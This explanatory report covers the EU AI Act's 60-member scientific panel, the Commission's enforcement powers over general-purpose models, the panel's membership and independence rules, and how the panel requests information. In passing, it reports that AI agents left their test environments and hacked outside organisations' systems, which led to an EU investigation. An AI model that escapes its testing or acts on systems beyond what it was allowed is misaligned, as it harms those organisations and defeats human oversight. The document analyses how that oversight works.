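# The EU AI Act's scientific panel of 60 experts and its part in overseeing general-purpose AI in 2026

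## What is the scientific panel, and which rules does it help to enforce?

The scientific panel is a group of 60 independent experts who advise the European Commission on the risks of powerful AI models. Its legal basis is Article 68 of the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, and the Commission appointed its first members on 1 June 2026. They work mostly with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The experts can warn the AI Office about a risk, advise it and help it test models, but the Commission decides whether to fine a company or take a model off the market.

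Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president in charge of technology, brought up the panel in an interview with Reuters on 9 October 2026. Virkkunen said that the safety of very capable models had become a hot topic internationally and that "we in Europe are well equipped for that", as quoted in The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). The reason Virkkunen gave was that "the AI Act covers the whole life cycle of these models". According to the copy of the Reuters report in Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), regulators were giving companies guidance on how to evaluate their models and how long to allow for it, and recommendations from the panel's 60 experts would inform that process. Both outlets paraphrase this part. The claim is fairly modest, since it gives the panel a say in guidance but no supervisory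 role.

Virkkunen was answering concerns raised in September, when *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reported that models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had left their test environments and reached the systems of real organisations, and that legal experts doubted how far the EU's powers extended to such cases. According to AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026), published three days before the interview, the EU replied that the Act forces companies to assess and reduce risks under threat of heavy fines or even bans. On the day of the interview, the panel held a special meeting about loss of control, where people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system.

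### Which models the rules cover

Most of the AI Act regulates what people do with AI. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview sorts AI systems into four levels of risk: banned practices, such as social scoring; high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applicants' CVs; limited-risk uses; and uses with minimal or no risk. That scheme fits badly with a model that can do many different tasks, from sorting CVs to writing malicious code. Legislators therefore gave general-purpose models their own chapter, Chapter V, with duties that apply to the model regardless of what anyone later builds with it. The panel mainly helps to enforce these rules.

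Article 3 of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. This definition is loose, so in July 2025 the Commission issued guidelines with a rough numerical test. Under the guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication) and it can generate language or generate images or video from text.

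The provider is the company or body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether or not it charges for the model and wherever it is based. The Act distinguishes the model from the AI system, which is the finished product. For example, ChatGPT is a system, and OpenAI's GPT models run inside it.

Stricter duties apply to models with systemic risk. The Act defines this as a risk that stems from the capabilities of the most advanced models, could have a significant impact across the EU (on public health, security or fundamental rights, for instance), and can spread at scale. Under Article 51, a model falls into this category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act calls these "high-impact capabilities" and presumes a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The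 Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after a formal warning from the panel, based on criteria such as the number of parameters, benchmark results and the number of business users in the EU.

Training compute is usually estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, the figure is 1.2 × 10²⁵ and the presumption applies. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks. It may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission may reject the argument.

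Compute is a convenient trigger because it is easy to count and can be estimated before training ends. But it is a crude measure of what a model can do, since a smaller model with better training data may be more dangerous than a larger one. The Commission can change the threshold through secondary legislation, and the panel's tasks include advising on which models belong in the category.

### What providers must do

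Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must keep technical documentation, including how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the AI Office on request. It must give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties unless their model poses systemic risk.

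For models with systemic risk, Article 55 adds the duties that matter most for the panel:

- to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from the model's development, release or use;
- to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
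- to protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack.

These articles leave many details open, such as how much testing is enough and which risks a company has to look for. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, fills in much of this detail. Independent experts drafted it in consultation with companies, academics and civil society groups. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, while the chapter on safety and security is only for providers of models with systemic risk. A company that signs the safety chapter commits to writing down a framework for managing risk, sending the AI Office a report on each new model, and examining four named risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

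Signing the code is voluntary. A signatory can use the code as evidence that it meets its duties, while a company that doesn't sign must show compliance in some other way. The European Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed the code and are implementing it. At the start, in the summer of 2025, Meta refused to sign and xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter.

There is a decent case for Virkkunen's phrase about the whole life cycle. The duty to mitigate risk in Article 55 expressly includes risks from a model's development, and the Commission's guidelines count a model's life cycle from the start of its main training run. But Article 2 excludes research, testing and development activity before a model reaches the market, and the definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used only for research or prototyping before release. The Act does cover testing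 "in real world conditions", but that term refers to planned trials of a product for its intended purpose, which hardly describes an agent breaking out of a laboratory exercise.

So the claim looks strongest for a model that a company already sells in Europe and weakest for one it has kept in-house. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, and that the cases raised doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from testing.

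### The Commission's powers

National authorities enforce much of the AI Act, but Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the chapter on general-purpose models. The Commission entrusts this work to the AI Office. The Act lists the enforcement powers roughly in order of increasing severity.

Under Article 91, the Commission can send a provider a request for information, demanding the documentation the provider must keep and any other information needed to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for false or incomplete answers. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. The panel can ask the Commission to send a request when the panel needs the information for its own work.

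Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself after consulting the member states' representatives on the AI Board. It can do this if the information it has received is insufficient to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after a warning from the panel. The provider must give access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, and this access can include source code. The Commission may appoint outside experts, including members of the panel, to carry out the evaluation.

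Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. It can request risk reduction only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. If the provider offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. The Act calls these measures "requests", but a provider that does not comply is liable to a fine.

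**Fines (Article 101).** The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. The 3% limit applies once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion risks a fine of up to €600 million. The Commission must find that the provider intentionally or negligently broke the substantive rules, failed to answer a request for information properly, refused access to a model or ignored a requested measure. The 7% maximum mentioned in the Reuters report carried by Dunya News applies to prohibited practices such as social scoring, not to breaches of the model rules.

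The Commission has held these powers only since 2 August 2026. Providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, so for a year a company could break the rules without risking a fine. Asked about the AI Office's capacity, Virkkunen replied that from August 2026 providers would have to answer requests for information and, where necessary, open their models to inspection, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) also identifies the power to demand access to frontier models as the main change. Providers that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring it into compliance.

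### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026, a week before enforcement began. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, but did not delay the rules for general-purpose models. It left Articles 51 to 55, 68, 88 to 94 and 101 unchanged. These cover the compute threshold, the providers' duties, the panel's mandate, the Commission's powers over models and the fines.

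Some changes affect the panel's field. The Commission can no longer approve a code of practice through a formal legal act that makes it generally valid across the EU. Instead, it publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate. According to the regulation's preamble, such codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption that a signatory complies. A new paragraph in Article 64 entitles the AI Office to adequate resources, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so it does not itself provide any money. Member states that call on the panel's experts may have to pay them, now at the same rate the Commission pays.

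The largest change concerns products. The AI Office now has sole responsibility for most AI systems whose maker, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. It also supervises AI systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines. For these systems, it can enter business premises in the EU, copy and seal records, question staff and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. For the models themselves, Articles 91 to 93 give it no right to enter premises, and Article 101 provides for no daily penalties. As a result, when one company makes both a chatbot and the model inside it, the AI Office has stronger tools for investigating the chatbot than the model.

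### Timeline

The Act has taken effect in stages, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains. The following dates matter for the panel and general-purpose models.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 June 2024 | The European Parliament and the Council sign the AI Act. |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force. |
| 7 March 2025 | The Commission adopts Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454, with the panel's composition, procedures and voting thresholds. |
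| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the Code of Practice. |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for providers of general-purpose models. |
| 1 June 2026 | The Commission appoints the scientific panel and the Advisory Forum. |
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus enters into force. |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers over providers of general-purpose models begin. |
| Late August 2026 | The Commission sends requests for information to more than 30 AI companies. |
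| 9 October 2026 | The panel holds its special meeting on loss of control; Reuters interviews Virkkunen. |
| 14 October 2026 | Euronews reports an EU investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic. |
| 5 November 2026 | The European Commission updates its page on the panel, which names a chair and a vice-chair. |

### The panel, the AI Board and the Advisory Forum

Two other bodies that advise the Commission on the Act are easily confused with the panel. One is the AI Board, which has one representative from each member state and works mainly to keep the 27 countries applying the Act in the same way. The AI Office consults the Board before evaluating a general-purpose model, and the Commission must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion when judging a code of practice for such models.

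The Advisory Forum represents people with a stake in the rules. Its members come from civil society, academia and industry, including start-ups and smaller firms, and they can be employees of companies that build AI. EU agencies such as the Agency for Fundamental Rights and the cybersecurity agency ENISA have permanent seats, as do the European standardisation bodies. The European Commission appointed the Forum on the same day as the panel. The Commission's announcement, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), describes a remit that covers the whole Act, including standardisation and implementation problems.

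The panel's brief is narrower and more technical. Its members serve in a personal capacity for renewable 24-month terms, and the Act requires them to be independent of AI providers. The European Commission lists their core tasks as alerting the AI Office to systemic risks, advising on how to classify and evaluate general-purpose models, and supporting market surveillance (authorities' checks on AI products already on sale). National authorities can also call on them.

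Under Article 90, the panel can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a formal power that neither the Board nor the Forum has. This is a reasoned warning that a particular model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. An alert can lead the Commission to designate the model or evaluate it.

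## Who are the 60 experts, and how were they chosen?

Most of the panel's 60 members are academics. The others come from non-profit institutes, organisations that test AI models, and bodies linked to the public sector. The Commission picked them from more than 1,000 applicants, according to *CISPA researcher Mario Fritz appointed to Scientific Panel of EU AI Office* (Michely, 2026), an announcement from the German cybersecurity research centre where Fritz works. The Commission needed people who know the most capable models well enough to help supervise the companies that make them, but who don't work for those companies. It also had to reserve four-fifths of the seats for European nationals.

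### The call for experts

The European Commission opened its call for candidates on 16 June 2025 and closed it on 14 September. Its announcement, *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025), sought 60 members, the most the rules allow. Under its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the Commission sets the number for each term after consulting the AI Board.

The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) required candidates to have a PhD in a relevant area or equivalent experience, plus professional experience and "proven scientific impact" on AI research or the study of AI's effects. They also had to be independent of AI providers when they applied. Applicants submitted a letter of motivation, a CV and a declaration of interests, and could add a statement from a public authority vouching for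 their expertise.

Candidates also had to show expertise in at least one of eight fields:

- evaluating what models can do, for example through benchmarks, adversarial testing or "human uplift" studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a task;
- methods of risk assessment, including safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use);
- technical safeguards and company practices, from filters and watermarks to incident response;
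- risks from misuse and deployment, such as chemical and biological weapons, mass manipulation, discrimination and loss of control;
- offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding unknown software flaws or running attacks autonomously;
- providers' own security, including the theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work);
- "emergent" risks that come from a model's own tendencies or new abilities, such as deception, self-replication or recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI;
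- measuring the computing power that goes into training.

The last field matters because the compute threshold for systemic risk is of little use unless somebody can check a company's compute count. Law is not a separate field, but a lawyer could qualify through expertise in fundamental-rights assessments or risks to fundamental rights, which appear in the call under evaluation and misuse.

The Commission took another eight and a half months to choose the experts. It announced the appointments on 1 June 2026, two months before its enforcement powers began.

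Members serve 24-month terms, and the European Commission's Implementing Regulation sets no limit on how often the Commission can renew them. The Commission put qualified candidates it didn't appoint on a reserve list, which stays valid for the panel's whole term. If it dismisses a member, for instance for breaking the rules on independence or confidentiality, it can appoint a replacement from that list. The replacement serves only the rest of the term, and the Commission must try to preserve the panel's mix of expertise, nationality and gender.

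### Nationality and gender

The nationality rules cover 30 countries: the 27 EU member states plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Those three belong to the European Free Trade Association (EFTA) and take part in the EU's single market through the European Economic Area (EEA). Each of the 30 countries may have no more than three nationals on the panel, and should have at least one if a qualified candidate has applied and the panel can still cover the necessary expertise. At least four-fifths of the members, or 48 of the 60, must be nationals of these countries.

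The European Commission's list of members gives a nationality for each person:

| Nationality | Members | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| EU states with three members each | 21 | Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain, Sweden |
| EU states with two members each | 12 | Austria, Czechia, Finland, Lithuania, Netherlands, Romania |
| EU states with one member each | 14 | Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Denmark, Estonia, Greece, Hungary, Ireland, Latvia, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Slovakia, Slovenia |
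| EEA states outside the EU | 2 | Iceland, Norway |
| Other countries | 11 | Canada (2), United Kingdom (2), United States (2), Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland, Ukraine |

The panel has 47 EU nationals, one Norwegian and one Icelander, so 49 of its 60 members count towards the required minimum of 48. The Commission would break that rule if it replaced two of the 49 with, say, Americans. No member comes from Liechtenstein, but that is a breach only if a suitable candidate from there applied and the Commission could have included them.

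Vincent Lenders, the Swiss member, is among the 11 others because the Implementing Regulation counts EFTA countries towards the 80% only if they also belong to the EEA, and Switzerland does not. The Commission's June 2025 notice left out this condition and asked for 80% from "the EU or EFTA Member States". Zenner (2025), in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, also counted Switzerland towards the 80%. The panel meets the requirement either way, with 49 qualifying members, or 50 if Switzerland is counted.

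Zenner, who works for a member of the European Parliament but was writing in a personal capacity, had a larger complaint about the quotas. The Implementing Regulation needed the member states' approval, and he says they used this to press for a seat each. He doubted that countries as small as Malta or Cyprus could each supply an expert on the most advanced AI, and wanted the Commission to use the exceptions in the rule and choose the best people. The Commission found at least one expert from each of the 27 states.

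The quota probably reduces the panel's expertise less than Zenner feared, because it is based on citizenship rather than place of work. Luxembourg's only member, Michèle Finck, is a law professor at Tübingen in Germany, and Ireland's only member works in Cambridge. This also makes the quota a poor measure of European expertise. Sahar Abdelnabi and Maksym Andriushchenko both work in Tübingen but count as Egyptian and Ukrainian, while Alessandro Abate of Oxford fills one of Italy's three places. The upper limit may have reduced the panel's expertise more, because seven countries, including Germany and France, have reached it, and the Commission could not have taken a fourth candidate from any of them, however good.

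The panel's members do not represent countries. Article 68(4) of the Act, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, bars them from seeking or taking instructions from anyone. ELLIS (2026), a European network of AI researchers, nevertheless used captions such as "Representing Italy" when it announced the appointment of ten of its researchers.

The gender rule is looser and sets no minimum. The Commission must ensure balance "to the extent possible" and, when choosing between two equally qualified candidates, must prefer the one from the underrepresented gender. Going by first names, about 25 of the 60 members are women.

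### Fields and employers

Computer scientists make up much of the panel. The best known is Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on the neural networks behind today's models. He also chairs the International AI Safety Report and sits on a separate United Nations panel on AI. Raja Chatila, an emeritus professor of robotics at Sorbonne University, has long worked on the ethics of autonomous machines and belonged to the expert group that advised the Commission on AI before the Act existed. The researchers ELLIS named include Fredrik Heintz of Linköping University, Maarten de Rijke of the University of Amsterdam, and Sebastian Cygert of Gdańsk University of Technology and NASK, a Polish national research institute.

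The legal scholars include Finck and Céline Castets-Renard. Finck's institute has a seat on the other new advisory body, the Advisory Forum, according to the University of Tübingen's *Michèle Finck and the CZS Institute for AI and Law* (2026). Judith Simon works on the ethics of information technology, Jakub Growiec is an economist, and Cassidy Nelson and Jassi Pannu specialise in biological risks. Two members have held political office, Halldóra Mogensen in Iceland's parliament and Emilija Stojmenova Duh as Slovenia's minister for digital transformation.

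Other experts come from organisations outside universities that study or test advanced AI. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and related behaviour. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, founded an institute that promotes independent audits of AI companies. Mantas Mazeika is a research scientist at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit (CAIS, 2026). They tend to know how leading AI companies test their models, which is hard to learn from published papers alone.

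At least four members also helped to lead the drafting of the Code of Practice, as chairs or vice-chairs of its working groups: Bengio, Castets-Renard, Markus Anderljung and Matthias Samwald. Samwald works at the Medical University of Vienna and is one of two Austrians on the panel (MedUni Vienna, *Matthias Samwald appointed to the EU AI Act’s scientific panel*, 2026). These four know better than almost anyone what the code's commitments were meant to achieve, but if the AI Office asks for advice on how well the code works, they would be judging work they helped lead. The independence rule doesn't address this, since it concerns ties to companies.

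Zenner had asked for independent evaluators, specialists in advanced AI instead of generalists, and people in their twenties and thirties who would do the actual work. The Commission seems to have largely met the first two requests.

### The chair and vice-chair

Members recommend a chair and a vice-chair from among themselves by simple majority (at least 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled), and the Commission then appoints them. Both serve for the length of the panel's term and can be reappointed once, while ordinary members can be reappointed any number of times.

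The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Ó hÉigeartaigh is a professor at the University of Cambridge and has spent much of their career on the extreme risks of new technologies, including as the first executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Moës, an economist, has led The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy. Both were in these roles by 16 November 2026, when they joined the chair of the AI Board for a discussion at the Advisory Forum's second meeting, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

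Ó hÉigeartaigh is now based at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The University of Cambridge lists two other panel members from the centre, Lorenzo Pacchiardi and José Hernández-Orallo, and two who used to be there, Charlotte Stix and Anna Katariina Wisakanto. Five of the 60 members can't carry a vote, but the overlap reflects how small the field of research on advanced AI risks is, and how many of its specialists have worked together.

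The chair has some influence over who does what, because the Commission consults the chair before it assigns members to tasks.

### The independence rule

Article 10 of the European Commission's Implementing Regulation sets the central test. During their term, members may not be employed by or have a contract with any company or body that provides AI systems or develops general-purpose models, if this could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity.

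Without the qualification about affecting independence, the rule could exclude nearly everyone who is competent to serve. Anyone who pays for a ChatGPT subscription has a contract with OpenAI, and a university that releases its own AI system may count as a provider. Most of the panel works at universities. The qualification requires the Commission to judge how much a particular contract matters. The call for candidates omitted it and flatly banned employment by a provider or a contract with one, so applicants read a stricter rule than the regulation's. The wording had already been contentious. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI model providers see EU Commission finalize panel of scientific experts*, reported that the final regulation differed significantly from a draft on conflicts of interest.

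The rule sets no waiting period. A researcher could leave an AI company one month, apply the next, and return after the term ends.

Disclosure is meant to catch what the ban misses. The European Commission's declaration form, which every applicant had to complete, covers:

- jobs, consultancy, legal representation and unpaid posts in the past five years with any organisation that has an interest in the panel's field;
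- a part in such an organisation's decisions, or a vote on its scientific advisory body, over the same period;
- research support in the past five years, whether to the applicant or to the applicant's research institution;
- current investments of more than €10,000 in one such company, or 5% of its voting rights;
- patents and other intellectual property that the panel's work might affect;
- expert testimony for an interested organisation, and posts in which the applicant represented interests or defended an opinion in the field, in the past five years;
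- relevant interests of a spouse, children or parents.

This is much broader than the ban. Experts must list campaigning against AI companies on the form, as well as working for them. The definition of close family leaves out siblings, though a final question about "any other elements" could cover them.

A declared interest is not automatically a conflict of interest. Commission officials review the declarations, and the AI Office also checks public information such as applicants' publications. If they find that an interest could compromise someone's independence, or that a reasonable person might think so, they can refuse the appointment or attach restrictions, such as keeping the member out of certain meetings, drafting work or votes. Members must update their declarations whenever their circumstances change.

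The Commission must publish members' CVs and declarations of interests, and its web page on the panel links to them. The Commission takes technical steps to keep the forms out of search results. Article 12 of the Implementing Regulation does not require it to publish its assessment of a declared interest or any restrictions it has imposed. An outsider can therefore learn that a member once worked for an AI company, but may be unable to find out whether that member takes part in decisions about the company.

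### Members with ties to AI companies

The ban does not apply to jobs that have ended. Brundage worked at OpenAI until October 2024, less than a year before the call closed. Jacob Hilton, a British member, is also a former OpenAI researcher. Karl Tuyls, a Belgian, worked at Google DeepMind and co-founded H, a French AI company, which he left in 2024. All three held jobs of this kind within the declaration form's five-year window, so the form covers them.

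Staff at AI companies often receive part of their pay in shares, and a former employee who kept them would profit if the company did well. That financial interest may matter more than the old job. The Implementing Regulation does not forbid members to own shares in a provider, but leaves the question to the declaration and the Commission's review. A former employee could therefore pass the employment test even with a large shareholding.

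It is less clear how the ban applies to people who run evaluation organisations. Apollo Research, which Hobbhahn helped to found and run, has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before their release. Hobbhahn is not an employee of either company, and any agreement with them would normally be Apollo's. Read literally, the ban covers only contracts that a member personally holds. But an organisation's contracts can matter as much to someone who helped to found and run it as a personal contract would. A stricter reading based on the member's real economic interests would fit the purpose of the rule better.

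Experts can depend on AI companies for access as well as money. METR, a non-profit where the Swedish member Hjalmar Wijk has worked as a researcher, does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it has relied on them for access to models. An evaluator who wants to see the next model before release has a reason to stay on good terms with its developer.

The AI Office has started to work out a finer test for the outside evaluators whom companies use to meet their duties under the Act. At a workshop on 15 July 2026, it presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal for scoring these evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* explains that evaluators should be free from a provider's "managerial, financial or operational influence". That standard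 addresses the real problem more closely than a question about contracts does. The Commission could borrow from it when reviewing panel members' declarations, although it isn't the panel's legal test and the AI Office says its views may change.

Funding can also reach researchers indirectly. During a dispute over the UN's AI panel, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported close links between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The EU's ban would not cover a grant from an investor in an AI company, because the investor is not a provider. The question about research support might cover it, if the Commission regards the donor as having an interest in the field.

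### The argument over including them

Before the Commission chose the panel, Zenner argued for including experts with ties to industry. The best AI researchers often have some contact with industry, through research grants, policy work or contracts for adversarial testing. A panel without them would lack people who have found dangerous capabilities in real models, and would struggle to challenge companies' claims. Zenner thought the ties were acceptable as long as enough other members had none and the panel was "impartial as a group".

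The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a human rights organisation, had argued the opposite a year earlier in a letter to the Commission, *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024). In it, Kris Shrishak and Johnny Ryan wrote that AI companies had invested heavily in think tanks and universities to influence regulators indirectly. They objected to the Act's idea that the AI Office can "actively manage" conflicts. Quoting David Michaels, a former head of workplace safety in the US government, they said that a conflict of interest "cannot be managed. It must be eliminated." If the Commission could not find enough experts without conflicts, they wrote, it should put those with conflicts on the Advisory Forum, whose members openly represent interests.

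Shrishak and Ryan also warned that an AI company could challenge a Commission decision in court if a panel member with a conflict of interest had contributed to it. In *D&A Pharma v Commission and EMA*, decided in March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice annulled the Commission's refusal to authorise a medicine because of doubts about the impartiality of the expert group that had advised on it. If a panel member whose organisation earns money from OpenAI helped to evaluate an Anthropic model, for example, Anthropic could argue that a competitor was paying its evaluator.

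Much of the disagreement depends on how many experts have the necessary knowledge and no ties. ICCL was confident that the Commission could find them, because public money supports excellent academics across Europe. But its letter also quotes Jonathan Kanter, a senior US competition official, who said it was "increasingly rare to encounter a truly neutral academic expert". If Kanter is right, a strict ban on conflicts would leave a rather small pool, and the nationality quotas would shrink it further. Zenner's position has a different weakness, because the law requires each member to be independent, and a balanced group does not excuse a member who isn't. A single conflicted member also has little effect on a vote of 60 but can have a lot of influence on a team of three.

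Excluding all these experts would reduce conflicts of interest, but the panel would lose a lot of valuable knowledge. That knowledge is most useful in general work where no single company's interests are at stake, such as designing tests or advising on which capabilities to worry about. Their ties are most harmful when a task concerns a company they have worked for or one of its competitors. The Commission can already keep members off such tasks, and it must consider possible conflicts when it assigns work. Publishing the restrictions it imposes would let outsiders check that it does so.

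## How does the panel work, and how can it get information from AI companies?

Under its rules, the panel works mainly in teams of three, which the Commission picks from the 60 members for each task. A team cannot order an AI company to hand over anything. If it needs information that only the company has, it must win the support of 20 members and then convince the AI Office before the Commission sends the company a demand. Members can get much deeper access, including to a model's weights, if the Commission appoints them to test the model on its behalf.

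### What the panel can work on

Article 68(3) of the Act sets out the tasks. For general-purpose models and the systems built on them, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 68*, the panel's work includes:

- advising on which models pose systemic risk, and on how to classify models and systems more generally;
- helping to develop tools and methods for evaluating what models can do, including benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks);
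- helping to develop other tools and templates;
- alerting the AI Office to possible systemic risks.

The words "in particular" introduce this list, so the AI Office can ask for other advice on these models too.

The remaining tasks concern AI products already on sale. The panel helps national market surveillance authorities when they ask and supports their joint work across borders. It can assist the AI Office with the "Union safeguard procedure" in Article 81, through which the Commission settles disputes between countries over action one of them has taken against an AI system.

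Members can do a lot of this work from published research and their own experience. For example, they can write a benchmark for hacking skills without knowing a company's trade secrets. They have a harder time advising on whether a particular model belongs in the systemic-risk category without information from the company, because companies often don't publish how much computing power they used or all their test results.

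### How a task starts, and who gets paid

The AI Office can ask the panel for advice, and national authorities can do so through the AI Office. Members can also take up a subject on their own initiative at any time.

Under Article 7 of the European Commission's Implementing Regulation, the Commission consults the panel's chair and may then appoint one member as rapporteur, to lead the task, and two as contributors. It considers members' expertise and availability, possible conflicts of interest and security concerns. Members can volunteer, and the Commission must consult them before appointing them.

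The regulation is inconsistent about who appoints the rapporteur. Article 7 has the Commission do it, Article 15 refers to a rapporteur appointed by the secretariat, and the preamble names the chair and the secretariat together. Only the preamble gives the chair an equal part in the choice, and it carries less legal weight than the articles. The difference between the two articles is small in practice, because the secretariat consists of the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service.

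The secretariat manages conflicts of interest, checks that members follow the rules and complete the tasks they have taken on, and processes requests from national authorities. It also proposes the panel's rules of procedure. Members adopt these by simple majority in agreement with the secretariat, so they need the consent of the office they advise to change how they work.

Pay depends on who asked for the work:

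| Work | Pay |
|---|---|
| Rapporteur or contributor on a task that the AI Office requested | The Commission pays. |
| Support for a national authority | The member state may have to pay, at the Commission's rate. |
| Work on members' own initiative, including an unprompted warning about a model | None. |
| Meetings, votes and comments on drafts | None, but the Commission reimburses travel and, where the secretariat agrees, subsistence. |

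The Implementing Regulation sets no pay rates for experts and refers to the Commission's general rules on paying them. The original Article 69, which RGPD's *Article 69 Access to the pool of experts by the Member States* still shows, left the Implementing Regulation to set the fees for member states, but it never did. The Digital Omnibus closed that gap, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database.

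Members' unpaid work could be considerable, since the European Commission's call for experts told candidates to attend meetings systematically, help prepare them and comment on documents. A professor on a full salary can probably do this work more easily than someone at a small non-profit. The pay rule also favours the AI Office's priorities over the members' own, because experts are paid for working on a question from the AI Office but not for investigating a model that worries them.

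### A request for assistance, step by step

When a team wants the Commission to request information from a company, it submits a "request for assistance" to the AI Office under Articles 15 to 17 of the Implementing Regulation.

Suppose a company reports that it trained its new model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the 10²⁵ threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk. The AI Office has doubts and asks the panel how to classify the model. The Commission consults the chair and appoints a rapporteur and two contributors. They suspect that the company left a second stage of training out of its count. If that stage took 2 × 10²⁴ operations, the real total would be 1.1 × 10²⁵ and the presumption would apply. They can check this only with the company's training records.

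The rapporteur drafts a request that names the three team members, states its purpose and argues that it is necessary and proportionate. The request is necessary only if the rapporteur can't carry out the task without the assistance, so it isn't enough that the records would be useful. To be proportionate, it may not exceed what the task needs in amount, scope, level of detail or type of information. In this case the team would ask for records of the computing power used in each training stage, but not for the training data or the source code.

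These conditions suit a narrow factual question like this one. They are much harder to meet for a team that suspects a problem with a model but doesn't yet know what to look for.

At least a third of the panel, or 20 of the 60 members, must then authorise the rapporteur to submit the request, whereas a qualified alert needs a majority. The lower threshold makes sense because a request for assistance is not an accusation, and a minority of experts can have good reasons to look further.

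The AI Office then has two weeks to decide. It makes its own assessment of whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking into account the need to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. It can ask the rapporteur for more details before it decides, and the two weeks start only when it has received a complete request. If the rapporteur submits the request on 1 February, the AI Office should decide by 15 February. If it asks for details on 11 February and receives them on 18 February, the deadline moves to 4 March. The regulation doesn't limit how often the AI Office can ask for more details.

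If the AI Office considers the request unnecessary or disproportionate, it must give the panel its reasons. The regulation provides no appeal, but the AI Office must report regularly to the AI Board on the requests it has received and its decisions. The member states would therefore notice if it kept refusing the panel's requests.

The Commission might not contact the company even after a favourable assessment. The AI Office "may" prepare a decision, and the Commission "may" then issue the request for information under *Article 91* of the AI Act. When referring to the panel's tasks, that article wrongly cites Article 68(2), which covers who can be a member. The Implementing Regulation cites the correct paragraph, so this is presumably a drafting error and seems unlikely to matter.

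If the Commission goes ahead, the company receives an ordinary request for information. Its lawyers may reply for it, but the company remains responsible for what they send. The two-week limit does not cover this stage, and the AI Office can hold a structured dialogue with the company before the Commission sends the request, so the team could easily wait a couple of months for the records it wants.

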